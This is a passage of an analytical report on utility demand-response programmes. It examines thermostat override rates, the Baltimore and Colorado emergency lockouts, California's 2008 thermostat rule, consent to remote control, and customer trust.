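Even with perfect data, a study has to choose whether to count the homes that override or the home-hours lost. If 150 of 1,000 homes override during a three-hour event, the override rate is 15% of homes. But the event covers 3,000 home-hours, and the share the utility loses depends on when people override.

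- If all 150 override with half an hour to go, the utility loses 75 home-hours, or 2.5%.
- If all 150 override after the first half hour, it loses 375 home-hours, or 12.5%.

The same 15% override rate can also result from very different behavior over a summer. Suppose the utility calls fifteen events, Sacramento's maximum. If the same households override every time, 85% of participants never override. If every household instead has an independent 15% chance of overriding each event, only about 9% (0.85¹⁵) never override. An evaluator could therefore report the same rate for each event whether most participants never took back control or nearly all of them did at least once.

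In the Ontario data, overrides occurred on about 5% of days, but 1,649 of the 2,133 households (77%) overrode their thermostat at least once.

| Study | What people overrode | What the figure counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brandon and colleagues | Their own schedule | Overrides per household per day | 1.7 |
| Blonz and colleagues | Their own schedule or the price-following feature | Summer weekdays with an override in peak hours | About 5% |
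| Sarran and colleagues | Events, typically of three hours | Overall override rate | 12.9% |
| Edison study | Events of various lengths | Participants, per event | About 15% |
| Quebec simulation | Simulated winter events | Events | About 21% |
| Navigant, as Kane and Sharma report it | One event length, eight hours | Participants overriding or opting out | Up to 30% |
| *Exploring thermostat override behavior* | Events | Share of control overridden | 35% |

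Ranking these programmes by their override rates would therefore be a mistake. To compare its programme with another's, a utility needs at least the length of each event, the time of each override and the number of separate households involved.

### What predicts an override

**Heat and duration.** Hot weather is the most obvious influence on overrides, and the evidence for it is consistent. In Ontario, households overrode on 2.8% of days when the temperature stayed at or below 70°F and on more than 6% of days when it passed 80°F. Sarran and colleagues also list outdoor temperature and event length among the main predictors. The Edison study, however, found that similar shares of participants overrode short and long events. With only 403 thermostats, it may have missed a modest difference, or some people may override as soon as they notice an event, regardless of its length.

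**The size of the adjustment.** It seems likely that people override a four-degree change more often than a two-degree one, but the evidence is weaker than later papers suggest. Kane and Sharma fitted a curve to the time that passed before people who stayed at home changed the temperature by hand. For changes that increased cooling, half had occurred by

T = 0.537 e^(−0.083d)

where T is in hours and d is the size of the person's correction in degrees Fahrenheit. This gives about 27 minutes for a correction of 2°F and 17 minutes for one of 8°F.

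Here d is how far the person moved the setpoint, which may differ from how far a utility or a schedule had moved it before. More than half of the corrections followed an earlier change by the same user. The curve also covers only people who acted within two hours, so it cannot show what share of households would tolerate a given adjustment. Méndez and colleagues cite the paper as evidence about the size of "imposed" adjustments, which goes beyond what Kane and Sharma measured.

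A large correction isn't always a sign of great discomfort. An air conditioner runs until the room reaches the chosen temperature, but some people think a lower setting cools the room faster. Kane and Sharma found that about 20% of users changed the setting several times in a row, which is consistent with this belief. A utility could test how much the size of its own adjustment matters by randomly assigning homes to a two-degree or four-degree increase.

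People who often change their thermostat on ordinary days also tend to override events, according to Sarran and colleagues. *Factors Affecting Override Behavior during Demand Flexibility from High-Resolution Smart Thermostat Data* (2022), a study of about 5,000 ecobee households in the United States, found that a history of overrides was critical in predicting the next one. This may be because a household has a lasting reason to override, such as a stuffy bedroom or a baby at home, or because it learned from one bad event to cancel the next. *Exploring thermostat override behavior during direct load control events* supports the first explanation, because it sorted users into "compliant" and "non-compliant" using general information about their behaviour and preferences, without any record of past events.

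A utility could use such a prediction to give milder events to people who are likely to object. It could also use it to turn those people away, which would raise the programme's average saving and lower its override rate without making anyone more comfortable.

*Factors Affecting Override Behavior* found that overrides differed significantly between building types, with semi-detached houses generally having the most. It treats this as a correlation that may help programmes with little data of their own. Insulation, air conditioner size and the kind of people who live in such houses could all help explain the difference. The study also analysed seasons separately, because people may respond differently to a cold room in winter than to a hot one in summer. Kane and Sharma found little seasonal difference in timing. People living alone took about 28 minutes to make a two-degree correction for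 comfort in either season, and about 15 minutes to make an eight-degree one.

**Reasons other than temperature.** Pathak and colleagues sent short surveys to the phones of adults in 20 homes in Colorado and Massachusetts, some after a thermostat change and others at random times, asking what they had recently adjusted and why. Of the 220 answers that gave a reason, 54% mentioned being too hot or too cold, and 47% gave at least one reason unrelated to temperature, such as a daily routine or wanting more light. Nineteen answers involved another person, and only one mentioned money.

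The survey covered windows, blinds and clothing as well as thermostats, and took place in autumn with no events under way. Reactions to temperature were more prominent when a thermostat change had triggered the survey, so the results don't show that half of all overrides have nothing to do with heat. But they suggest that even a utility with a perfect model of the temperature in every room would fail to predict many overrides. They also give little support to the idea that people weigh the reward each time they adjust the thermostat. What people believe about an event also matters. Anderson and colleagues found that an emergency alert in California reduced overrides.

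### Whether few overrides mean that people are content

Blonz and colleagues conclude from the low override rate in Ontario that customers were willing to accept slight discomfort for lower bills. Companies can make a similar argument about any programme in which most people let events run. The argument has some merit, since turning down a thermostat is easy and people who are really uncomfortable will usually do it. But households may leave an event alone for several other reasons.

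**Nobody was home.** The Ontario experiment gives the clearest evidence on this because its thermostats had motion sensors. For each hour, Blonz and colleagues measured the gap between the actual temperature and the one the household normally chose for that hour in July, and counted it as discomfort only if a sensor had detected somebody. They then divided households into three equal groups by how often people were home during peak hours before the experiment.

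Air conditioners ran less in all three groups, by nearly the same amount, but only the third of households that were usually at home became measurably less comfortable. Between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m., their homes were on average about half a degree further from the temperature they preferred. In the other two thirds, the change was 0.01 degrees, indistinguishable from zero. As Blonz and colleagues acknowledge, this difference is partly due to how discomfort is defined, since an empty house is counted as having none. It is still the right definition for judging consent to discomfort, because people who were at work lost no comfort and so had no reason to override.

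A low average override rate can therefore hide a much higher rate among the people affected. If all overrides came from the third of households that were usually at home, an overall rate of 5% would mean 15% in that group. The real concentration is probably lower, because sensors often picked up more movement just before an override, which suggests that some people came home to a warm house and turned the temperature down.

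Half a degree may be too small a change for most people to feel, which could explain why they did not override it. If so, the absence of overrides shows that the feature did no harm, but not that anybody weighed comfort against money and chose money. Blonz and colleagues' comparison, of between 37 and 57 Canadian cents per degree of discomfort, assumes that people made that choice.

People's thermostat settings give better evidence of inattention. Méndez and colleagues studied 1,263 Californian households with ecobee thermostats over nine years. They placed 63.4% in a group that used only the factory's schedule names (Home, Sleep and Away) and kept the house at much the same temperature under all three. This group's settings stayed stable over the years, even during the 2020 pandemic, when many people were suddenly at home all day. The researchers infer that these households set up the thermostat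 once and never went back to it.

The study looked at schedules, not overrides, so the same people may well have adjusted the temperature by hand whenever they were hot. This is a reason to keep the two kinds of evidence separate. People can leave a slider deep in an app's menus unchanged for years because they forget about it, so the 72% in Ontario who ended with their original setting are weak evidence of satisfaction. People adjust a thermostat by hand in response to how the room feels at that moment, so the scarcity of overrides is somewhat more informative.

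Effort is a weak explanation for why people did not override their thermostats more often. Blonz and colleagues point out that households did override, and on the days one would expect, so the effort cannot have been prohibitive. The 77% of households that overrode at least once evidently knew how. This is their best argument that the results reflect more than a default effect, but it applies less well to devices that people do not normally touch. In the Canadian experiment with automated controllers, nine in ten overrides were on thermostats, perhaps partly because a thermostat is in plain view on the wall while a water heater is in the basement.

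Some people do not override an event because they do not know they can. This matters less with a thermostat, because changing the setting as usual overrides the event, even if the person does not know there is one. The mother in Deer Park, Texas, turned her thermostat down half an hour into a test she had not heard about. Not knowing matters more when a person sees that the temperature has changed by itself and concludes that they cannot control it. It matters most with equipment such as a switch on an outdoor compressor, which gives the household no control to adjust. During a lockout, overriding is impossible, so the override rate is zero however people feel.

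**Someone else in the house decided.** A thermostat records one setting for everyone in the house. An event may run without interruption even if one person is hot, because another wants the reward or pays the bill. Kane and Sharma found that people in shared homes corrected the temperature about as quickly as people living alone. But they measured the time until somebody acted, so their data would not show a person who had been talked out of acting.

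**Override rates can fall because unhappy people leave.** If 200 of 1,000 households override every event and the other 800 never do, the override rate is 20%. If half of the 200 leave after the first summer, the rate falls to 100 in 900, or 11%. The programme looks more acceptable, although nobody in it is happier. A fall in the override rate over several years therefore means little unless the utility also reports how many people left.

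A high override rate is just as easy to misread as a low one. Some overrides save energy, as when someone turns the air conditioning down before going out, and a household that cancels one event because it has guests may be glad to take part in the next. In Ontario, people cancelled the feature for an afternoon far more readily than they turned it off permanently.

A low override rate is still good evidence of how much of the reduction in demand will last, which is what the utility most wants to know. It is good evidence of how people feel only where somebody was at home, the temperature had clearly changed and the means of override was within reach. Ecobee's records include motion, temperature and every manual change, so researchers could calculate a rate for those hours alone. Approval rates for AI agents' requests have the same problem, because a user may click to approve a request without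 reading it.

Finding out why people did not override a device requires asking them. Pathak and colleagues' phone surveys are well suited to this because those sent at random times also reach people who have left the thermostat alone. The researchers describe a second phase in which they control the same households' thermostats to imitate events and continue the surveys. Participants who let an event run could then say whether they were comfortable, putting up with it, or unaware of it.

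## When override is withdrawn: emergencies and public anger

Utilities reserve lockouts for grid emergencies, so people may belong to a programme for years before they experience one. Baltimore's programme had run for four years before its first lockout, and Colorado's for six. In late 2007, California regulators proposed writing lockouts into the building code, but they dropped the idea about two months later, before anyone had installed a thermostat under the rule.

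### Baltimore, 22 July 2011

Customers in BGE's PeakRewards programme chose how much control to give up. BGE paid $50 a year for 50% cycling, $75 for 75%, and $100 for 100%, which stops the compressor altogether. It paid the same sum again when it installed the device. But the Maryland Public Service Commission explains in *The EmPower Maryland Energy Efficiency Act Standard Report of 2012* (2012) that BGE cycled everyone at 50% in events it called itself. The higher levels applied only when PJM, the regional grid operator, declared an emergency, and it had not done so since the programme began. Customers on 100% had so far been paid twice as much as those on 50% for the same cycling.

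On Friday 22 July 2011 the temperature in Baltimore reached 108°F, according to CBS News' *Md. To Review BGE Energy-Saving Program Complaints*. A transformer at a BGE substation overheated, and BGE had to take it out of service. PJM declared an emergency for BGE's area but not for the rest of Maryland, and BGE activated all three cycling levels. About 70,000 customers lost their air conditioning completely from 11:30 a.m., the Associated Press reported in *BGE Sorry For Long AC Shutoffs During Heat Wave* (2011).

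Some homes reached 90°F or more, according to the Baltimore Sun's *Energy-saving plan angers BGE customers as AC goes out* (2011). Lisa Larcher, a customer, had been without cooling for nearly six hours when she rang BGE to leave the programme. She said it was scary "not being able to control your environment". Any customer could ask BGE to turn the air conditioning back on during an ordinary event, but in an emergency BGE accepted only requests based on health, and customers had trouble getting through to make them.

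BGE also had trouble restarting the air conditioners, which it did by radio. Mark Case, the executive in charge, told the Sun that many earlier requests to turn units back on had jammed the signals. BGE was also restoring power gradually, which further delayed some homes. Jeff Andrade's online account showed that his event had ended at 6:46 p.m., but his air conditioner did not start until 8.

Press reports said the event lasted anywhere from six to ten hours, and the commission's figures account for most of the difference. The emergency lasted 6 hours and 34 minutes, which matches the "six-hour event" in the Associated Press' *Heat Helps Trigger BGE Energy-Saving Program* (2011). BGE then cycled everyone at 50% for another 1 hour and 11 minutes to wind the event down, which brought the average to 7.75 hours. If control began at 11:30 for everyone, it should have ended at about 7:15. A household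 that went ten hours without cooling would have waited until 9:30. Late signals and the gradual restart could account for some of these cases, and BGE suggested that some participants had other faults. If the commission's average comes from BGE's records, it may be too low, because customers told the Sun that the records showed their cooling as restored while it was still off.

BGE told the Sun the next day that about 1,700 customers had left or reduced their cycling level. CBS News, apparently a little later, reported 2,500 departures and 1,300 other changes, together 1.1% of the 350,000 customers enrolled. That 350,000 may be a count of devices, since the commission counted 356,701 devices at the end of the year. Some houses have two devices, so the share of households was probably slightly higher.

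At first the commission saw nothing wrong. "Everything is spelled out in the agreement," its spokeswoman told the Sun. By the following March it had concluded that the main problems came from poor education and communication, and it listed five of them.

| Problem | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Customers had forgotten their cycling level | Remind them before each summer, and explain who might want a lower level, such as homes with elderly people or small children |
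| Customers did not know about the emergency | Try to contact them the evening before |
| Nobody had experienced more than 50% cycling | Consider using each customer's chosen level in BGE's own events, which rarely last more than four hours |
| Callers waited a long time on hold | Put more staff on the phones in emergencies |
| Radio signals did not get through | Give priority to commands meant for the whole system |

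None of these remedies would have let a hot customer turn the air conditioning back on. Case had said that BGE might allow everyone to override in an emergency, but the commission did not include this in its list. BGE sent customers a letter of apology. In Power Magazine's *Demand Response Demands Response*, the trade journalist Kennedy Maize also blamed BGE for failing to communicate.

Poor information was part of the problem. Maize quotes a customer, Elaine Rafferty, who was told when BGE fitted her thermostat that the air conditioner would be off for about 15 minutes at a time. That fairly describes 50% cycling, in which a compressor might stop for 15 minutes in every half hour, but it is badly wrong for 100% cycling. Another customer, Christopher Miccio, told the Sun that a BGE phone operator had described shutdowns of about four hours, but his lasted nearly nine.

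### How BGE changed the programme

BGE followed some of the commission's advice. It came to recommend against 100% cycling for people who are elderly, have medical conditions, are home much of the day, or have children or pets there. It lets customers sign up for texts or emails about emergencies. Under its *Peak Time Rebate* (2014) tariff, which pays people for using less on certain days, it notifies customers the evening before a scheduled event. Such notice would be hard to give when a failing transformer causes the emergency.

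BGE did not adopt the idea of rehearsing at the higher levels. In 2025 it was still telling customers that it would cycle their devices at up to 50% on ordinary event days and at the level they had chosen in emergencies, as it had before 2011.

It closed this gap only by abolishing the higher levels. From 1 April 2026, according to BGE's *PeakRewards Air Conditioning Program*, every participant is on 50% cycling and earns $10 a month from May to September. Customers who were already on 50% still get about $50 a year, but the season is a month longer. Those who were on 100% get half their previous payment and no longer risk a complete shutdown. The programme is closed to new participants, and BGE steers customers towards another that uses smart thermostats.

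Customers can now tell from an ordinary event how hard BGE will cut their air conditioning in an emergency, but not for how long, because BGE still sets no time limit on emergency events. BGE's *Emergency Air Conditioning Load Management Events* suggests spending the event in the basement, at a pool or at the cinema. Customers still cannot override an emergency event, and BGE cancels any override they had already scheduled for that day.

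### Colorado, 30 August 2022

Xcel Energy's AC Rewards programme in Colorado paid customers $100 for enrolling and $25 a year after that, and they could normally opt out of any event. On 30 August 2022, with temperatures in the 90s, an unexpected outage in Pueblo left Xcel short of power, and the company locked the thermostats of about 22,000 customers for several hours. This was apparently everyone in the Colorado programme, since WPXI (2022) gives the same figure for its membership. KNSI's *22000 Colorado Xcel Energy Customers Lose Control of Thermostat* (2022) gives a figure of 45,600, which covers every state where Xcel runs the programme.

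Tony Talarico tried to turn up the air conditioning at his partner's house in Arvada and found a message that the temperature was locked because of an energy emergency. He told the television station Denver7 that the thermostat was stuck at 78 or 79°F (*Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'*). Other customers reported on social media that their homes had reached 88°F.

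A thermostat locked at 79°F should turn on the air conditioner when the room gets warmer than that, so a house at 88°F must have had a higher locked setting, an air conditioner that could not keep up, or a hot room far from the thermostat. None of the coverage explains which.

Emmett Romine, an Xcel vice president, defended the lockout, saying that customers had chosen the programme for its incentives and that it helped everyone. He called the experience "a bit uncomfortable for a short period of time". Talarico replied that he had not known a lockout was possible, and that an emergency to him meant danger to life, such as a massive wildfire. Even a very rare lockout did not seem right to him.

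Many of the people Xcel locked out had probably joined recently. According to an Xcel Energy evaluation notice, easier online enrolment tripled the programme to just over 12,000 devices by August 2020. If the 22,000 customers in 2022 had about one device each, at least two in five had been members for no more than two years. This was the programme's first lockout, so longer-standing members had not experienced one either.

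Xcel does not seem to have changed its rules soon afterwards. Its *2022 Third Quarter Colorado DSM Roundtable Update* (2022), published ten weeks later, reported over 6,300 new participants in the first nine months of the year but mentioned neither the lockout nor any change in its handling of emergencies. A Colorado General Assembly brief on demand response notes that the state again had high temperatures and a power plant outage in August 2025. This time Xcel Energy (2025) asked all its customers to set their thermostats to 78°F or higher from 3 to 10 p.m., almost the temperature at which it had locked Talarico's. The request doesn't show that Xcel had given up lockouts, since a utility can use both on the same day.

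The Colorado lockout was much milder than Baltimore's for anyone whose air conditioner could still run at 79°F. Denver7 found only dozens of online complaints among 22,000 customers, but they suggest that some people minded losing control even when the heat was moderate.

### California's proposed rule

No lockout ever took place in California, so the objection there cannot have been to heat. The California Energy Commission's *2008 Building Energy Efficiency Standards* (2007), a draft building code, would have required a "programmable communicating thermostat" with most new central heating and cooling systems. Each thermostat would have contained a radio receiver that the owner could not remove.

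Under the draft, the thermostat would by default raise the cooling setpoint by 4°F during a price event, when electricity was expensive, and the customer could change it at any time. During an emergency event, the thermostat would have to carry out a command to change the setpoint "by any number of degrees", and the customer could not change it back.

Arthur Rosenfeld, a member of the commission, argued that emergency control would be needed only once every few years, and that without it people would face rotating outages that shut down everything, including traffic lights (Science Space Robots, *Outrage at California Plan to Control Thermostats*, 2008). If everyone in the state shared the pain, he said, there would be "a lot less pain to go around" (Banderas News, *California Wants to Control Home Thermostats*, 2008). But the rule would not have made everyone share it, because it covered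 only new buildings and some replacement equipment, and even at its peak California was building only about 200,000 homes a year.

The draft also lacked the health and safety exemptions that officials had promised, according to Electricity Forum's *State proposes to take control of home temps*. A consumer group and a local builders' association wanted customers to have an override. ACHR News' *Contractors Cool to Utility Control of Thermostats* reports that the commission first gave way by proposing to let people refuse emergency control. The protests continued, and on 15 January 2008 Rosenfeld and the commission's chairman, Jackalyne Pfannenstiel, directed staff to take the thermostats out of the code. In their notice, which the blog post *Hot enough for ya* (2008) reproduces, they still called the device a valuable tool but said that consumers must be able to opt in or out.

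In Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Selling the Smart Grid* (2008), Pfannenstiel said that the Energy Commission could require a device in people's homes but had no authority to define the emergencies in which others would use it, so it could not reassure anyone about them. She also recalled that utilities would have changed temperatures by only "a few degrees" and that customers would have had an override. But the draft set no limit for emergencies, and customers gained the override only with the January revision, so critics who feared unlimited control had read the original text correctly.

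The technology returned in the 2013 building code, which made a similar device optional for homes and mandatory for commercial buildings, according to Southern California Edison's *2013 Title 24 PCT*. By then it was called the "occupant controlled smart thermostat".

### The case for a lockout

Rosenfeld, BGE and Xcel each gave part of the case for refusing overrides in an emergency. Put together, it runs as follows:

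1. A blackout harms everyone, including the people whose air conditioners the utility wants to control.
2. If people can override, too many of them will do so when the grid most needs the reduction.
3. The utility pays participants to accept the control.
4. Participants agreed to it beforehand.

| | Baltimore | Colorado | California draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Failed transformer and extreme heat | Power plant outage and heat | An emergency signal, with "emergency" undefined |
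| Limit on discomfort | None at 100% cycling | Setpoint of 78–79°F, by one account | None |
| Payment | $50–100 a year | $100, then $25 a year | None |
| Prior agreement | Yes, with a choice of level | Yes | None |

The last two premises do not apply to California. A state can sometimes justify controlling devices without consent, as Germany does for large new ones, but it needs to define the emergency and limit the control, and the Californian draft did neither.

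Blackouts are a real danger. In August 2025, grid operators deliberately cut off some customers in Baltimore to protect the system. ReliabilityFirst's *August 2025 Baltimore Load Shed Event RF Analysis* (2025) attributes the emergency to the risk of overloading lines that bring power into the area, and says that the wider region had enough generation. In such cases, cutting demand in Ohio may do little for Baltimore, so the utility has to cut it locally. BGE said its 2011 event cut demand by more than 600 megawatts and helped to avoid rolling blackouts. That is more than a tenth of the 5,238 megawatts that PJM expected BGE's area to need on the day of the 2025 event. No one can confirm that the 2011 cut prevented a blackout, but a cut of this size plausibly could have.

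It is less clear that a lockout serves the participants themselves. If BGE had rotated outages an hour at a time, a healthy customer on 100% cycling might have preferred a turn without power to six and a half hours without cooling. The first premise therefore supports a lockout mainly as a way to protect other people, such as someone who depends on medical equipment or is stuck in a lift.

The second premise is about how much more a lockout reduces demand than an event that people can override. In ordinary events, about 4.5% of the remaining homes drop out each hour. At that rate, about a quarter would have overridden by the end of BGE's emergency, and the utility would have lost some 150 of its 600 megawatts. The loss would have been larger if those air conditioners then ran at full power to cool their homes. It would also have been larger because heat leads to more overrides and few ordinary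 events shut the compressor off completely. A utility that badly needs the last hundred megawatts has good reason to worry about overrides.

But people also put up with more when they believe the emergency is real. Overrides fell in California in 2022 after the state sent an emergency alert to mobile phones. BGE's thermostats display the word "SAVINGS" during an event, which gives a hot customer no reason to think that their neighbours might lose power. Before it relied on compulsion in 2011, BGE had not tried giving a clear warning while still allowing overrides, so the event is not proof that compulsion was necessary.

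The payment is a stronger argument for BGE than it first appears. Ordinary events were the same for everyone, so the extra $50 a year for 100% cycling compensated customers only for the risk of an emergency. A customer who joined on those terms in 2008 would have received $400 before the first emergency, including the installation payment. Insurers similarly collect premiums for years in return for a promise they may never have to keep. Xcel's payments were less clearly tied to the risk, since they also covered ordinary events, and the reported terms did not let customers accept less money to avoid lockouts.

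BGE's payments also misled customers. Those who moved from the 50% level to the 100% level earned more and noticed no difference, summer after summer, so they could reasonably conclude that the higher level had no drawback. The payment also went to the account holder, although the whole family got hot.

### Binding oneself in advance

The argument depends most on the fourth premise. When customers complained, Maryland's regulator and Xcel both answered that the programme was voluntary. People often bind themselves in advance for good reasons. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses orders his crew to tie him to the mast and to ignore him if he begs for release, so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Philosophers call this a Ulysses contract. It makes sense when people expect their judgement to be worse later.

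The comparison with Ulysses doesn't fit a hot afternoon very well. Ulysses knew in advance what the Sirens would do to him, but a customer signing up doesn't know how hot the bedroom will be that afternoon or whether the baby will be ill. By five o'clock that day, the customer knows both. The customer may still not know the state of the grid, but the utility can send a message explaining it.

A better reason for binding oneself is that the reduction depends on many people at once. Let *c* be the cost to a household of sitting through the emergency, *b* the cost to it of a blackout, *p* the chance of a blackout if everyone overrides, and *N* the number of homes. Suppose also that there is no blackout if nobody overrides. Every household then does better if all of them are locked in than if all of them override, provided that

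c < pb

But a single household that overrides raises the risk by only about *p/N* on average, so acting alone it will override whenever

c > pb/N

As an invented example, let *c* be the harm the heat does to each household. Suppose a blackout would be ten times as bad and has an even chance of happening if everyone overrides. Each household's expected loss from a blackout is then 5*c*, far more than its loss from the heat. With 350,000 homes, however, one household's override adds only about 0.000014*c* to its own expected loss. Each household therefore has a reason to override and a reason to want everyone, itself included, prevented from overriding. On this view, a participant can object to the lockout at the time and still have been right to agree to it.

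The agreement would be fairer if it bound everyone who benefits. BGE had signed up about 40% of eligible customers, and Xcel had 22,000 participants among 1.3 million Colorado electricity customers, or less than 2%. Everyone else could run their air conditioners as they liked, although in Maryland they contributed something, since a typical household paid $1.77 a month towards BGE's device control. The arrangement was therefore closer to hiring some customers to protect the rest than to a pact among equals, and people hired to do a job can usually quit if they give up the pay.

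### Agreeing to something one has never felt

People can give informed consent to something they have never experienced. Patients do so when they agree to an operation after a surgeon explains the worst outcomes and how likely they are. BGE's customers had some of this information. Case said BGE's written materials explained what 100% cycling meant and how an emergency differed from an ordinary event, and anyone who chose 100% had reason to expect a complete shutdown.

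Customers had much less information about how long a shutdown would last. BGE told the Sun that it avoided being too precise in its promotional materials because it could not predict the weather, and described "typical" events instead. BGE could not have known how long an emergency would last, but it could have stated the longest shutdown it would allow, or said that there was no limit.

Experience had also misled customers. On a day hot enough for the compressor to run constantly, a home would lose two hours of cooling during four hours at 50%. In the emergency, a customer on 100% lost about seven hours of cooling, which included all of the first 6 hours and 34 minutes and half of the remaining 1 hour and 11 minutes. Customers on 100% had therefore agreed with a reasonably good idea of how severe the control could be, but a poor idea of how long it could last. In Colorado, someone who, like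 Talarico, had not known that lockouts existed had not given informed agreement to one, whatever the terms said.

Medical exemptions are necessary but do not resolve this objection, because they protect only the people most at risk and leave everyone else with the same unlimited commitment. They also failed in practice in 2011, when a sick customer had to get through to an overloaded call centre and then wait for a radio signal on a jammed network. An exemption works better if the customer can register it before the summer, but some people do not know that heat is dangerous for them until the house is already hot.

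A time limit like Sacramento's answers the objection more directly, but it reduces how much the grid can draw on at once. With a limit of four hours per home, BGE would have had to rotate its customers through the emergency, and the same homes could have supplied only about 365 megawatts at any one time instead of 600. Another possibility is to limit the temperature. A switch that holds the compressor off does not respond to how hot the room is, whereas a thermostat locked at 79°F lets the air conditioner restart when the room gets warmer than that. For a person with a weak heart, a guaranteed temperature limit is more useful than a time limit.

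Rehearsals are the most convincing answer, and the Maryland commission was right to suggest them. A four-hour event at 100%, with an override available, would have shown customers most of what they had agreed to. It could not have shown them what a seventh hour was like, but some would have moved to a lower level in June instead of leaving in anger in July. BGE would have lost some of the reduction it was counting on, but only from customers who did not understand the commitment and might have left after the first emergency anyway.

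A utility could also allow overrides in an emergency and charge for them. A BGE customer who turned the air conditioning back on might lose that summer's credit, up to $100 under the old terms. Many people who were only annoyed would probably wait, while someone with a feverish child would pay. The agreement would then work like most other contracts, which people can break if they pay a penalty. The penalty would hurt poorer households most, and they may have joined because they needed the money, so the utility should waive it for anyone who had registered a medical need beforehand.

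## Trust: why people accept remote control, and whether it survives a bad event

About 99% of the customers in BGE's programme neither left nor changed their cycling level soon after the Baltimore emergency of 2011. Presumably some still trusted the company, while others wanted the summer credit or never got round to phoning. An enrolment count doesn't show who stayed for which reason, although these groups may behave very differently the next time something goes wrong.

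### Trust, reliance and consent

*Knowing Me, Knowing You* (Fell, Shipworth and colleagues, 2015) draws on research on organisations to define trust as "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable" to another, in the expectation that the other will do something important to the first party. A household that trusts its utility lets it control the air conditioner because it expects the utility to stop before the house gets too hot.

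Reliance does not require such an expectation. People rely on a programme when they keep using it because it works or because leaving is a bother, even if they think poorly of the company behind it. Consent is permission, and someone who distrusts their utility can still give it by reading the terms, seeing that they allow fifteen events and an override, and signing. Someone who trusts BGE may be in its programme only because they moved into a house with one of its switches, without ever having given permission.

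People can also trust a company in one respect and not in another. *Giving Power to Energy Networks* (Van Hummel, Russell-Bennett and colleagues, 2024) divides trust into competence, honesty and benevolence, meaning consideration for other people's interests. Its survey of 612 Australians, about half of them in rural New South Wales, found more trust in the competence of the companies that run the wires than in their honesty or benevolence. The project's partners included a network company. *Taking Charge* (Fell, 2016) found a similar pattern in a survey of 2,002 British bill-payers. Only 6% considered their supplier untrustworthy when it came to keeping the electricity on, but 29% did when it came to acting in their best interest.

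BGE failed in both ways in 2011. Better radio equipment would have dealt with the jammed signals but would not have helped the customer who had been led to expect 15-minute interruptions.

### Who says yes to remote control

Fell's August 2014 survey showed each person one of five electricity plans, chosen at random. Four had prices that varied with the time of day, and two of those came with a thermostat that could respond to the price automatically. Under the fifth, the supplier could switch the heating off and on for short periods, in return for a flat price of 12p per unit instead of about 14p. The temperature would change by less than 1°C, and the household could override the supplier as often as it liked.

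Direct control was the most popular plan, with 37% saying they would sign up and 30% saying they would not. For the four price plans, 25–30% said they would and 33–43% said they would not. People also expected direct control to leave them with more say over their comfort and routine than the price plans would. This makes sense because a household on a price plan has to organise its evening around the expensive hours. But the offer combined a discount, a temperature limit and unlimited overrides, so the result shows that many people accept mild control they can override, but not which feature persuaded them.

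Trust made a moderate difference. After allowing for age, income and other characteristics, each extra point of trust was associated with 0.285 points more willingness to accept direct control, with both measured on five-point scales. Moving from "fairly untrustworthy" to "fairly trustworthy" would correspond to a little over half the distance between "neither agree nor disagree" and "somewhat agree". Together, all the characteristics that Fell measured explained only about a tenth of the variation in people's answers. The link with trust was weaker for the two plans with an automatic thermostat, perhaps because those households would depend on a device they had set themselves.

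People who felt unable to control their energy bills were more willing to accept direct control. They expected to save more from it but did not like the plan any more than others did. Some people may therefore sign up out of resignation, and their enrolment could be mistaken for enthusiasm.

Other surveys support the link with trust. *Willingness to participate in direct load control* (Stenner, Frederiks and colleagues, 2017) found that householders who distrusted an Australian energy company were significantly less willing to register for its programme. In the survey by Van Hummel and colleagues, willingness to join was most closely associated with believing that the networks were honest and that risks and benefits were divided fairly. In the same survey, 38% of respondents would not let a network control anything in their home. None of these surveys shows that trust causes acceptance, since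 people who like the idea of a programme may therefore think better of the company offering it.

People's answers depend a good deal on how researchers ask the question. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT, 2025) surveyed 3,416 people in Britain for Smart Energy GB, which promotes smart meters. Some 64% approved of home energy automation, but only 6% of electric-car owners and 5% of heat-pump owners were comfortable with automating those devices. The last two figures are imprecise because a general survey includes few such owners. The gap still suggests that people accept automation more readily in principle than for their own devices.

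### What an override is worth

An override lets people join without trusting the utility very much. Suppose a household gains *g* if the utility behaves as it promised and loses *l* if it does not, and that the household puts the chance of good behaviour at *q*. Joining makes sense when

qg > (1 − q)l, or q > l/(g + l)

In an invented example, a household that could gain $25 or lose $100 worth of comfort has to be more than 80% confident in the utility to accept remote control. If an override limits the loss to $10, 29% confidence is enough. To lower the threshold that far without an override, the utility would have to raise the gain from $25 to $250.

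Xu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Promoting acceptance of direct load control programs in the United States*, asked 1,482 residents of California, Tennessee, Texas and Virginia whether they would let their utility install a switch on their air conditioner or a device that adjusts their thermostat. They then tested whether a $30 reward or an override would persuade those who had not said yes. Chen (2018), in *Social-Psychological Analysis of Demand Response Behaviors and Home Energy Management System*, gives the number of people in each group, which allows a rough comparison of the reward and the override.

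| Share who would accept | Switch | Thermostat device |
|---|---|---|
| With no conditions | 53% | 49% |
| With an override | 64–73% | 59–70% |
| With $30 | 58–67% | 55–67% |
| Never | 22% | 24% |

The figures are ranges because Chen describes one group as accepting when "both" the money and the override were offered, which could mean that either was enough or that they needed the two together. Under either reading, the override gained more acceptance than the money, by about six percentage points for the switch and three for the thermostat device.

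At least in surveys, an override raises willingness to join slightly more than $30 does. The experiment tested only one sum, so it cannot show exactly how much an override is worth to people. For the switch, 11% of people would accept it with an override but not for $30, so they would need more than $30 to give the override up. Another 5% would accept it for $30 but not with an override. Xu and colleagues found that older people, Republicans, white people and homeowners were more likely than others to prefer the override. People on low incomes were no more likely than richer people to change their minds for $30.

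A choice experiment can put a price on an override by asking people to choose repeatedly between tariffs that differ in several ways. If an extra euro raises a tariff's appeal by α and a feature changes it by β, the payment that would compensate for the feature is −β/α. A negative value means people would accept less money to have the feature. *What Will You Accept?* (Liepold and Madlener, 2025) reports such an experiment with 10,346 people in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. Options for keeping control had negative values, which agrees with the American result.

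But Liepold and Madlener also found that payment influenced choices more than any other feature, followed by the length and frequency of interruptions. This need not contradict Xu and colleagues, because the influence of money in a choice experiment depends on the range of sums offered, and a large enough payment will outweigh almost anything. Brown, of the energy organisation Slipstream, calls people's reluctance to give up control a "Control Premium" and argues that it often outweighs a clear financial return. The premium is a concept, without a sum attached. To measure it, a utility would have to offer real customers different payments at random, with and without an override, and count who joined.

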